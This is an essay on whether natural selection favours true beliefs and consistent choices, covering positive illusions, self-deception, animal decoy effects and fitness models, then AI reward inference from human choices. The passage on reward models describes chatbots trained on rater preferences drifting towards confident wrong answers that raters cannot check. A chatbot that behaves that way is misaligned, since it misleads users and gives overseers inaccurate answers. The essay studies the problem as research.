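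Kruger, Chan and Roese raised the more damaging objection that people underrate themselves just as predictably when a task is hard. Students think they are better than others at using a computer mouse but worse at programming. They think they are more likely than the average student to live past 70, but less likely to live past 100. In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy offered an explanation that requires no wish to feel superior. Suppose everyone expects a typical quiz score of 70, and a woman finds the quiz easy and thinks she got 90. She knows less about how others did, so she sensibly guesses that they scored between 70 and 90, say 80. If the quiz is hard and she thinks she got 50, she may guess 60 for the others. If everyone reasons like this, everyone will feel above average after an easy quiz and below average after a hard one.

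This explains some of the findings, but probably not all of them. In 2020 Ethan Zell and his colleagues combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found a strong tendency for people to rate themselves above the average person. The tendency was stronger for personality traits than for abilities, which fits the idea that illusions persist most easily where experience rarely contradicts them. It was also stronger among European Americans than among East Asians. Dweck had argued that this cultural difference is evidence against an evolved illusion, while Brown had argued that the illusion appears in every culture. Both were partly right, and the difference suggests that upbringing at least affects how strong the illusion is.

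The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Keith Frankish asked whether these self-ratings are beliefs at all. A boxer who announces that he will win may only be hoping, or trying to unsettle his opponent. Frankish suggested offering people rewards for accuracy to see whether they dropped their flattering opinions. Elanor Williams and Thomas Gilovich had published a similar test in 2008. Someone who claimed to rank above 70 per cent of others on a trait, for example, could bet either on beating a randomly chosen person on a test of that trait or on a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of winning. On the whole, people had no preference, which is good evidence that they believed their ratings.

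Whether such beliefs are useful is less clear. Dunning cited a study in which teenage girls who thought they knew a lot about birth control, regardless of how much they actually knew, were more likely to become pregnant within a year. This is a bad outcome for most of the girls, but it doesn't show that the belief reduced their fitness, since pregnancy can produce descendants. In 2019 Michael Dufner and his colleagues pooled 299 samples and found that people who overrate themselves tend to be happier. New acquaintances also tended to think well of them, but people who had known them for a long time did not.

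Marcus thought that positive illusions might be by-products of more general habits, such as looking harder for flaws in arguments that people dislike. People do this even with arguments about capital punishment, which have nothing to do with their own merits as people. McKay and Dennett replied that the benefits of positive illusions might help to preserve such a habit despite the other mistakes it causes. This is possible, but it weakens their case, because the habit would then be the adaptation and the illusions only one of its more useful results.

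### When overrating one's strength pays

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, offered a model in which a false belief about oneself raises fitness. The journal *Nature* published it in 2011. Two rivals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets r and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each rival's expected gain is therefore

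P(fights and wins) × (r − c) − P(fights and loses) × c + P(claims unopposed) × r.

Rivals claim the resource whenever they think they are stronger. Each may overestimate or underestimate its own strength by a fixed amount. Each also misjudges its rival's strength, and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it.

Suppose that the resource is worth 10, a fight costs each rival 4, and everyone misjudges others by exactly one unit of strength. Nearly everyone judges their own strength correctly, but one man overrates his by one unit. When rivals differ by more than two units, neither kind of mistake affects what anyone does. The man's overconfidence matters in closer contests, where his average gains, counting equal numbers of stronger and weaker rivals, are as follows:

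| Difference in strength | Accurate man | Overconfident man |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 unit | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Between 1 and 2 units | 5 | 4 |

Against a close rival, an accurate man claims the resource only half the time, even when he would win a fight. An overconfident man always claims it when he is stronger, but he also gets into fights that an accurate man would avoid, against rivals between one and two units stronger than he is. If the two kinds of contest are equally common and a fight costs 4, overconfidence brings a net benefit. If a fight costs 8, he gains only 1.5 from the closest contests and loses 2 in the others, so he would do better to be accurate. Overconfidence is better only when the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight.

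Johnson and Fowler found the same threshold. Above it, selection makes everyone overconfident by the amount they misjudge others. When the resource is worth between a third and one and a half times the cost of a fight, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and a population of accurate individuals can also be stable if mistakes about rivals are small. When the resource is worth less than a third of the cost, selection favours underconfidence, as with Dennett's animal that wrongly believes it would lose to some rivals. In simulations where the size of people's mistakes varied, selection favoured overconfidence whenever the resource was worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight. Accuracy was stable only at a single point, and greater uncertainty about rivals favoured a larger bias.

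Johnson and Fowler's result, that selection can favour overconfidence, depends on the rule that people claim a resource only if they think they are stronger. A man who knew his own strength and claimed the resource unless his rival seemed at least one unit stronger would make exactly the same choices as a man who overestimated his own strength by one unit. He would also judge his strength accurately when he needed to climb a cliff or carry a child. Johnson and Fowler recognise that overconfidence produces the same behaviour as a more complex calculation of risk, and suggest that selection may have favoured it because it is simpler. That may be true, but the model cannot show it, because it includes no competitor who combines accurate beliefs with a bolder policy.

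### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Nobody in Johnson and Fowler's model can see how confident a rival is. In real life people can, and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that this is why people deceive themselves. Liars may give themselves away by seeming nervous, but people who sincerely believe what they say have no lie to hide. Acting boldly without the false belief would not work as well here, because the sincere belief makes the person convincing.

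In 2009, McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Critics had pointed out that someone who believes his own lie about where the food is cannot find it. In unpublished work by McKay and others, strangers met briefly and then played a game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other. People who scored high on a test of self-deception were, if anything, less likely to be chosen as partners when the stakes were doubled.

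Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argued that self-deception can be an adaptation because it hides the signs of conscious lying, spares people the mental effort of lying, and may reduce their punishment if others discover the falsehood.

Later experiments gave the idea some support. In a 2017 study, Megan Smith, Trivers and William von Hippel paid 306 people to watch videos of a man called Mark and then write about him. Some had to make him seem likeable and others unlikeable. They could stop watching whenever they wanted, and those who had to praise him stopped sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They came to like him more, and other people found their essays more persuasive. However, these writers had avoided learning more about Mark rather than hidden a truth from themselves.

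In 2019 Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele reported two experiments with 688 people in total. After a difficult test, half of them learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. This half privately rated their own performance higher than the other half did. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence by giving them imperfect feedback on their results, which made those participants more persuasive. With Egon Tripodi, they later studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater a side. Debaters' views shifted towards their assigned side, even when they were offered ten times as much money for accurate answers.

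These experiments show that people's beliefs shift towards what they would benefit from persuading others of. They do not show that this tendency evolved because it helped people persuade others. The discounting argument also applies to listeners, since a sensible listener should be less impressed by confidence if everyone is overconfident. This would help explain Dufner's finding that overrating oneself impresses strangers more than old acquaintances. Selection could still have favoured the tendency if ancestral people often had to win over people who did not know them well, but that is hard to establish.

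### How much of the presumption survives

Some commentators thought that McKay and Dennett had found too few useful falsehoods. Ackerman, Shapiro and Maner argued that unflattering beliefs about others can also help. A woman who underrates a man's commitment may make him court her harder, and people in couples stay faithful more easily if they underestimate how attractive other people are. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer suggested that people often misremember their past opinions because storing them accurately would use resources for little benefit. McKay and Dennett welcomed this suggestion, but it seems to fail their own tests, because the benefit comes from saving resources and not from the false memory.

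Schloss and Murray made the more basic objection that even if only a few kinds of false belief are useful, people may hold very many beliefs of those kinds. Many other beliefs, such as those about metaphysics, have no effect on reproduction, so selection does not correct them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber added that people take most of their general beliefs from others, often through long chains in which the content changes. Communities can therefore pass on falsehoods for centuries on subjects like religion and the character of foreigners.

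Schloss and Murray also imagined a robot whose internal map was false but guided it well. McKay and Dennett answered that such a map would not really be false. Like the calculator keys with swapped labels, the robot's internal states would stand for whatever they were connected to in the world, no matter how a programmer labelled them. They concluded that misinformation can be useful only against a broad background of accurate information.

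This is a good reason to think that people are mostly right about the things they deal with every day. But McKay and Dennett mainly looked for falsehoods that help, and ruling out most candidates does not show how many harmless or tolerated falsehoods remain. So their conclusion that survival and truth go together "in most circumstances" is better supported for practical beliefs than for beliefs in general. They also allow that selection may have produced some false beliefs because they were useful, which would rule out a guarantee of truth. The illusions are mostly exaggerations about things people otherwise know well. For example, a mother who overrates her child's intelligence still knows where the child is sleeping and whether it has eaten.

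## Whether selection favours consistent choices, and for whose ends

Beliefs affect fitness through the choices they lead to, so we might expect selection to shape choices more directly than beliefs. Economists judge choices by whether the preferences behind them are consistent, not whether they are correct.

### What consistent choice requires

Economists expect people's preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also expect a person's choice between two options to stay the same when a third, which the person doesn't want, is added. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens 2017) gives the example of shoppers who prefer a $150 television to a $200 one, but choose the $200 one once the shop adds a third at $500.

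Animals seldom choose the same thing every time, so biologists look at how often they choose each option. Suppose a bird picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, and a poor third option then attracts 20 per cent of its choices. If the third option is irrelevant to the choice between A and B, the bird should split the other 80 per cent in the same ratio as before, with 48 per cent going to A and 32 per cent to B. A weaker condition, called regularity, requires only that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. A's share may then fall below 60 per cent but should not rise above it.

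The usual argument for transitivity is that an inconsistent chooser can lose resources without gaining anything. Suppose a woman prefers a fig to an apple, an apple to a pear and a pear to a fig, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one she prefers. If she starts with a pear, a trader can sell her the apple, then the fig, then the pear again. She is now three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. A bird with circular preferences among three bushes might fly from one to the next without feeding until it ran out of energy.

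Suppose each option adds a fixed amount to an animal's fitness, and the animal always takes the one that adds most. Its choices will be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive, and adding a worse option will never change what it chooses. Selection for fitness would therefore produce consistent choices even if consistency itself were not selected for.

The money pump is ruinous only if something keeps offering the swaps, and a bird that gave up after two rounds would lose little. Consistency also doesn't ensure good choices, since a thrush that always preferred poisonous berries to wholesome ones would be consistent but would soon die. The argument from fitness is better, but it works only if each option contributes the same amount to fitness whatever else is available.

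### Three meanings of rationality

Alex Kacelnik, a biologist at Oxford, argued in 2006 that disputes about animal rationality confuse three standards. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or decision rational if someone reached it by good reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness in the environment where the animal evolved.

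Consistent choice, good reasoning and higher fitness do not always occur together. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked females from different genetic lines in a single transitive order, and that their preferences let them father more offspring. The flies probably did not make these choices by reasoning. People who use contraception may reason well and choose consistently while lowering their fitness.

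Pigeons in the laboratory can choose consistently and still get less food than they could. *Irrational choice and the value of information* analyses a procedure in which a bird chooses between two options with the same wait for food. One gives food less often but immediately signals whether food is coming. The other gives food more often, without a signal. Pigeons prefer the option with the signal, even though they can't use the information and end up with less food.

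In the wild, an animal would benefit from learning early that an attempt will fail. Suppose a predator takes 1 minute to find prey and 10 minutes to chase it. It catches one kind half the time, but learns whether it will succeed only at the end of the chase. It catches another kind only a fifth of the time, but can tell at once when a chase is hopeless and give up. The first kind takes 11 minutes for half a catch, or 22 minutes per catch. The second takes on average 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes for a fifth of a catch, or 15 minutes per catch. If the predator had to finish every chase, as the pigeon has to wait out every delay, the second kind would take 55 minutes per catch. A preference that wastes food in the laboratory could therefore have raised fitness where it evolved.

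Kacelnik also described animals that occasionally sample poorer sources of food. A bird that sometimes visits a bad bush seems inconsistent, but it will notice when the bush comes into fruit. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities*, draw on such cases to endorse his conclusion that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour.

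### Hummingbirds, starlings and hunger

Several experiments seem to show animals breaking the economists' conditions. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) tested 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta with artificial flowers, which were small wells of sugar water marked by coloured rings. In one treatment, each bird chose between flowers with 45 microlitres of a 30 per cent solution and flowers with 15 microlitres of a 40 per cent solution. In another, it also had a decoy flower with 10 microlitres at 35 per cent, which was worse than the 15-microlitre flower in both volume and concentration.

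Bateson and colleagues expected the birds to favour the small, strong flower, because human shoppers who see a decoy like this tend to move towards the option that beats it on every count. Instead, the birds' preference for the large, weak flower over the small, strong one grew when the decoy was present, although they ranked the flowers in the same order in both treatments. Seven of the 16 birds violated regularity, six of them by choosing the large flower more often with the decoy than without it. Bateson and colleagues concluded that the birds judged each flower against the others rather than giving it a fixed value.

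Another explanation is that the decoy made the birds hungrier. A person who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later is not inconsistent, because her appetite has changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that experimenters can describe options to people but have to train animals by letting them eat, which can change how hungry they are. The hummingbirds gained energy at 92 joules a second from the large flower, 82 from the small one and 60 from the decoy. If they spent a fifth of their visits on decoys, they probably took in less energy overall, which gave them more reason to concentrate on the richest flower.

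Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this explanation on starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter one. During training they also had one of two decoys. Both decoys were poor options, but one left the birds better fed than the other. Six birds ate only what they earned, while another six received extra food that made up the difference between the decoys.

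Birds in the first group tended to prefer the larger amount more strongly when they had trained with the less nourishing decoy, and in one comparison their choices violated regularity. In the group with equalised food, which decoy the birds had trained with made no detectable difference. Extra food also changed preferences in a similar way when there were no decoys. The experiment used so few birds that it could have missed a modest effect of the decoys themselves, but it shows that differences in hunger alone can make a consistent animal's choices look inconsistent.

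The same may be true of some grey jays in an earlier study. Jays that had been choosing between one raisin and three were later less willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins than jays that had been choosing between two options of one raisin each. But the first group had already collected about 62 raisins each, and the others only about 25, so the first group had less need to take the risk. The experimenter instead took the difference as a bias in how the jays valued the options.

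Hunger doesn't explain every inconsistent choice. *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, crawls towards certain smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one smell to another by about two to one. When a third smell was added, only about a tenth of the worms chose it, but the preference between the first two reversed, again by about two to one. The worms were following smells rather than eating, so a difference in food intake is an unlikely cause. The paper traces the effect to single sensory neurons, which suggests it could be a by-product of simple wiring.

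Frogs are another case. *Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog's mate preference* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports an experiment in which frogs had no significant preference between two mating calls until the experimenters played a third, less attractive one. The frogs then strongly preferred one of the first two.

Circular preferences seem to be less common than decoy effects. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of many sets of human and animal choices that found relatively few violations of transitivity. The fruit flies are evidence that selection produces consistent choosers, and the most serious evidence against that idea would be a species that kept violating transitivity.

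### When the best policy runs in a circle

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) asked in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* whether a well-adapted animal could violate both conditions without any change in its hunger. They imagined a forager that gains energy as fast as it can over the long run. Each food contains a certain amount of energy and takes a certain time to eat. While the animal eats one food, others may disappear or reappear, so the foods it can see now help predict what it can eat next.

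Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with three foods:

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

Suppose a bird has 20 minutes of daylight left. A and C will be gone a minute from now, whether or not the bird takes them. If B is there at the start, it will still be there later, and the bird can eat it again and again. A food that is missing at the start will not turn up. The best plan then depends on what is on offer:

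| On offer | Best plan | Energy | Next best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A, for 20 |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times, for 32 |
| A and C | A | 20 | C, for 18 |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times, for 32 |

The bird's first bites alone would suggest that it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is circular. Adding B also changes its first choice between the other two foods from A to C. Yet no other policy would give it more energy. C is worth taking first only if there is something to eat when it is finished, and B provides that.

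The argument from fitness goes wrong here because the value of C varies. C leads to 18 units on its own and 34 when B is present. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a summary of the work from the researchers' university, Bristol, gives the example of a developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. The houses take different lengths of time to finish, so whether to buy one can depend on which others are likely to be for sale afterwards.

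### Whether the animal is irrational or the description is wrong

The economist Herbert Gintis found the result unsurprising. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), he says the choices only seem inconsistent because there are really more than three options. The numbers support him. The bird is choosing among four plans: C followed by two helpings of B (34), B four times (32), A (20), and C alone (18). A single transitive ranking of these plans explains all four of its choices. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues make the related point that the axioms apply to one-off choices, including a single choice among rules for a whole lifetime, whereas an experimenter sees only single steps in a long sequence.

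This defence works for the model, but taken too far it would make the claim that selection favours consistency empty. If an observer can redescribe options freely, then "an apple when there is a pear on the table" can count as a different option from "an apple when there isn't", and no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. It seems reasonable to distinguish two options only if the difference changes what the chooser ends up with. B's presence meets this condition, because it adds 16 units to what the bird gets after taking C. Nobody has shown that the third smell changed what the worms ended up with.

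The animal could still lose out when the signs are misleading. Suppose an experimenter offers the bird A and B once and then removes everything. If it still behaves as though B will last, it will take 8 units when it could have had 20. Fawcett and colleagues think many laboratory animals may be in this position, because an animal usually can't tell from the options in an experiment what comes next. By Kacelnik's biological standard, such a bird is rational in the environment in which it evolved, even though its choices look foolish in the experiment.

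McNamara and colleagues showed that selection can favour these patterns, but not that it produced the ones biologists have seen. To test their explanation, the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who has found slime moulds breaking the same rules, suggested training animals on foods that disappear and return at different rates. If the model is right, the apparent inconsistencies should change with the schedule. Fawcett and colleagues expect such biases to be stronger in species that live on short-lived patches of food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazing animals. Glimcher (2022) instead explains human inconsistency by arguing that making choices more precise uses more of the brain's resources than the added precision is worth.

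### When an organism can be treated as a rational agent

According to decision theory, a rational agent facing uncertain outcomes should multiply the value of each by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. The philosopher Samir Okasha asked in 2011 whether evolved organisms would behave this way if value meant reproductive success. Huneman and Martens describe his example, in which an animal can have 5 units of food for certain, or an even chance of 9 units or 1, which also averages 5.

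Assume that each unit of food becomes one surviving offspring, so that a cautious animal has 5 offspring every year and a gambler has either 9 or 1, with equal odds. What selection favours depends on whether the gamblers share their luck. If the danger is a predator, some gamblers do well and others badly in the same year, and their line multiplies by about 5 a year, as the cautious line does. If the danger is drought, all the gamblers do well or badly together. After one good year and one bad year, each original gambler has 9 × 1 = 9 descendants, while each cautious animal has 5 × 5 = 25. Selection then strongly favours caution, although each animal faces the same odds in both cases.

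If a whole line multiplies by 9 in good years and by 1 in bad years, it has 9 descendants after one of each, the same as a line that triples every year. When good and bad years are equally common, the gamble is therefore worth only a guaranteed 3 units over the long run. An animal that simply averaged the outcomes would reach that value by giving the bad year a weight of 75 per cent, because 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that selection should make organisms pessimistic in roughly this way, and Fawcett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for environments that change between generations. The animal only needs a policy that gives bad years extra weight, not a false belief about the weather.

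Measuring success relative to the rest of the population restores the usual rule. If half the animals gamble, the population averages 7 offspring per animal in a good year and 3 in a bad one. Gamblers then average (9/7 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.81 times the population's mean, and cautious animals average 1.19 times. The cautious animal again looks like a maximiser, but what it maximises now depends on what its neighbours do, so an observer who knew only the food and the odds could not work out the best choice.

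Selection doesn't always maximise anything, either. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, but when two of them have children, on average one child in four inherits two copies and becomes seriously ill. Selection therefore can't produce a lasting population made up entirely of the fittest type. Okasha added in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve a common purpose. In some mice, a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype passes to about nine in ten of a male's offspring instead of half, although mice with two copies die early or, if male, are sterile. The haplotype can spread even though it harms many of the mice that carry it.

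### The person's goals and the genes' success

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that even a mind that maximised fitness perfectly might serve its owner badly. Genes cannot respond to events as they happen, so selection produced brains that can. Some responses, such as pulling a hand away from a flame, are fixed in advance. Others leave the animal with general goals and the ability to work out how to reach them, and the more freedom it has, the more easily its goals can diverge from reproduction. Stanovich holds that people are rational when they act to achieve their own goals, not when they leave as many descendants as possible.

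Stanovich and Richard West connected this with the errors people make in reasoning experiments. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) distinguishes quick, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). As *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001) describes their view, System 2's main function concerns normative rationality rather than evolutionary rationality. This is hard to reconcile with System 2 being an adaptation, since selection could have built it only if it raised fitness. A possible answer is that it spread because it helped people reach their goals in general, at a time when reaching them usually also meant having more descendants.

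The taste for sugar is a common example of the gap between what serves our genes and what serves us. Sweetness was a good sign of energy when the main sources were ripe fruit and honey, and our ancestors could rarely eat too much of either. In a town full of cheap sweets, the same taste leads people to eat in ways they regret. But the example mixes two problems. One is that the environment has changed, so the taste may no longer serve even the genes. The other is a real conflict of ends, since diabetes at 65 matters a great deal to the person who has it but usually has little effect on how many children they leave.

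The needless alarms that Nesse described show the conflict more clearly, because it arises without any change of environment. Selection could favour panicking once a week at unreal dangers if it saved a woman's life once in 20 years. She might reasonably prefer a calmer life with a slightly higher risk of dying, even if the panics increase her fitness.

Some evolutionary psychologists reject Stanovich's standard. Cosmides and Tooby (2021) say in *Adaptationism* that methods from mathematics, economics and philosophy are useful for new problems, such as producing scientific knowledge or understanding markets. But they think nothing justifies making these methods the measure of human rationality, because from an evolutionary perspective the methods serve the wrong goals. This is a fair objection to the claim that the mind is badly designed because it is poor at statistics. It is less relevant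 to someone choosing a pension, because she wants to know how to have enough money at 80, not what her mind was designed to do.

A more serious reply is that personal goals evolved too. People want health, friends, respect and the happiness of their children because such wants helped their ancestors reproduce, so it may seem artificial to contrast a person's goals with the spread of their genes. But the origin of a desire doesn't determine what would satisfy it. The desire for sex spread because it led to children, yet people can satisfy it without having any. Many people also want things that aren't closely connected with reproduction, such as finishing a novel or protecting a species of beetle.

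The reply does show that the genes' interests and the person's aren't simply opposed. The wish to eat a cake and the wish to stay healthy belong to the same person, and both have an evolutionary history. Stanovich answers that people can also judge their own desires, and that a desire is more fully someone's own if they would still want to have it after thinking it over. This is a plausible way to draw the line, but we can't apply it just by observing what people do. If a man buys a cake every afternoon and regrets it every evening, a record of his purchases won't show the regret.

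## How AI systems assume rationality when they infer what people want

A machine with only a record of the man's afternoon cakes would probably order him more cake. Engineers still have good reasons to learn what people want from their choices. Listing everything a good driver cares about is difficult, but engineers can easily record someone driving and have a program look for goals that would make the driving sensible. This is called reward inference, where a reward is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the person. The most common version is inverse reinforcement learning.

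A program that had inferred how much a driver values speed, safety and comfort could plan a journey on any road. If it only copied the driver, it would repeat the driver's mistakes and would have no example to follow on a road the driver had never taken.

### The softened rational-choice formula

To get from choices to goals, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. If it assumes that they always choose what is best for them, a single slip can ruin the inference. Someone who picks tea nine times and coffee once fits no fixed ranking of the two. Most researchers therefore assume that people usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably the better it is:

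P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options.

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value times β, which measures how consistently the person chooses. Suppose two options have values 1 and 0. If β is 2, the person takes the better one with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 88 per cent. If β is 0, they take it half the time, and if β is 10, almost always. Engineers call this noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, after a physicist who used a formula of the same form for the energies of molecules.

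The program uses the formula in reverse. If the man buys a cake on nine afternoons out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in value must be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If β is 2, a cake is worth 1.1 units more to him than no cake. The formula allows for random slips, but it implies that he values whatever he does more than half the time over the alternative, even if it is a habit he would rather not have.

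Developers use the same form when they train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two answers to a question and pick the better one, and a separate program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

fits their picks as closely as possible. This is the softened formula with two options and β set to 1. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, the scores move closer together but usually stay in the right order. Systematic errors are worse. Suppose 70 raters in 100 prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one because they can't check the facts. The wrong answer will then score about 0.85 higher, and the training will push the chatbot towards confident mistakes.

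### Telling goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that observation alone cannot solve this problem. They divide a person into goals and a planner, which turns the goals into actions and includes any biases. Any behaviour is then compatible with any goals, given a suitable planner. The man may love cake and plan well, or want to be healthy and have a weak will, or hate cake and always do the opposite of what he wants. Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, does not help. The last explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the goals and the planner. An explanation in which he has no goals and just does what he does is simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what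 people want or how they go wrong, which it cannot get from observation. An appeal to natural selection would be one way to try to supply them.

Economists already make such assumptions. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) describes an experiment in which the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for call-centre work a choice between a standard office job and a more flexible one, at varying wages. Some applicants chose the less flexible job even when it paid $5 less. Mas and Pallais took this as a sign of inattention, estimated that 25 to 30 per cent of applicants were choosing at random, and corrected for this before calculating how much pay people would give up for flexibility. That seems sensible, but the choices alone could not show that these applicants were inattentive, since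 a few may have liked fixed hours in an office.

### Learning people's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People know that students underestimate how long things take. A program that assumes people make only random mistakes cannot tell whether this student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later.

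Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn how people plan. They simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which held rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, misjudged the risk of slipping off course, or had trouble with temptation, either giving in to a small reward on the way to a large one or taking a long detour to avoid it. Each kind came in a steady version, which always did what its plan said was best, and a noisy version, which followed the softened formula. The program had to infer the rewards and then plan its own route. The table gives the share of the greatest possible reward it collected, averaged over the six kinds of people:

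| How the program modelled people | Steady people | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming the softened formula | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learned from people whose goals it was given | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learned without being given any goals | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect choice | 96% | 48% |

Learning how people plan therefore did better on average than either fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the gain from learning was small compared with the loss from using a network, which plans only approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, exact calculation collected 98 per cent of the possible reward and the learned planners about 87. But this conclusion holds only for the steady people. With noisy people, exact calculation did far worse than the learned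 planners, probably because it treated every slip as a clue to what the person wanted. In these small grids, wrongly assuming that people never slip did much more damage than overlooking their biases, since a steady person with a bias often still ended up on a good square.

The network that was not given any goals also relied on an assumption of rationality, because Shah and colleagues trained it to imitate perfect planners before showing it any biased behaviour. Without that initial training, it collected under 3 per cent of the possible reward. Learning weakened the assumption but did not remove it, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

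### When mistakes are informative

If a program knows what kind of mistakes someone makes, it can learn more about his preferences from those mistakes than from perfect choices. If he chooses perfectly and always takes an apple over a pear, the program can infer only that he likes apples more. If his choices follow the softened formula with β at 2, he will take the apple 88 per cent of the time when it is worth one unit more to him and 98 per cent of the time when it is worth two, so the program can estimate how much more he likes apples from how often he takes the pear.

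Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with other kinds of error. In one simulation, a driver wanted to merge into traffic, and the program had to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did almost the same thing whatever his preferences were, so watching him removed almost none of the program's uncertainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him, and would otherwise merge, so watching him removed half of the uncertainty.

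This works only if the program has a roughly correct model of the person's mistakes. Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and had the program interpret their behaviour using the softened formula. Its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she cannot see as far as a large one, and the program infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. The cake buyer's machine makes a similar error. The program did not need an exact model, though. When it knew which kind of bias a person had, it often did much better than with the softened formula, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength.

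All these people were simulated because researchers must already know someone's goals to check whether a program has inferred them correctly. With real people, researchers would have to infer the goals from behaviour or from what people say.

### How accurate the model must be

Nobody has a perfect model of human choice, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case it can do a great deal. A model can be almost right about people's behaviour in every situation and still lead to badly wrong conclusions about their goals, if it errs on exactly the actions that the program happens to observe. This would take an unlucky coincidence or an adversary. Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues showed that on average

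squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person,

where the error in the model measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, and c is larger the more sharply the person's choices depend on their goals. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the goals. The condition is roughly that if raising the value of something makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. That sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

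Hong and colleagues also tested the result on ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. A program had to infer the landing pad's location from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed they were skilled pilots put the pad in the wrong place. The program's estimate improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the player from a nearly perfect pilot to one who flew like the real players. This is encouraging, but it is one game, and the position of a landing pad is a much simpler goal than most things people want.

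These results do not conflict with Chan's. The softened formula can differ greatly from how a short-sighted person behaves, and Hong's limit on the error is then too loose to be much use.

Saxena and colleagues have since tested ten decision models, a new class of AI model that takes a described situation and a list of options and gives a probability for each option. The best four matched the spread of human answers more closely than language models did in a household spending survey, in economic games and in the call-centre experiment. In 2019, Shah and colleagues doubted that learned models of human planning would be practical in the foreseeable future. They based that judgement on the networks of the time, and it now looks too pessimistic for simple choices. But a decision model predicts only what people will choose, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, even perfect predictions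 would not show which choices were mistakes.

### Language models' predictions about people

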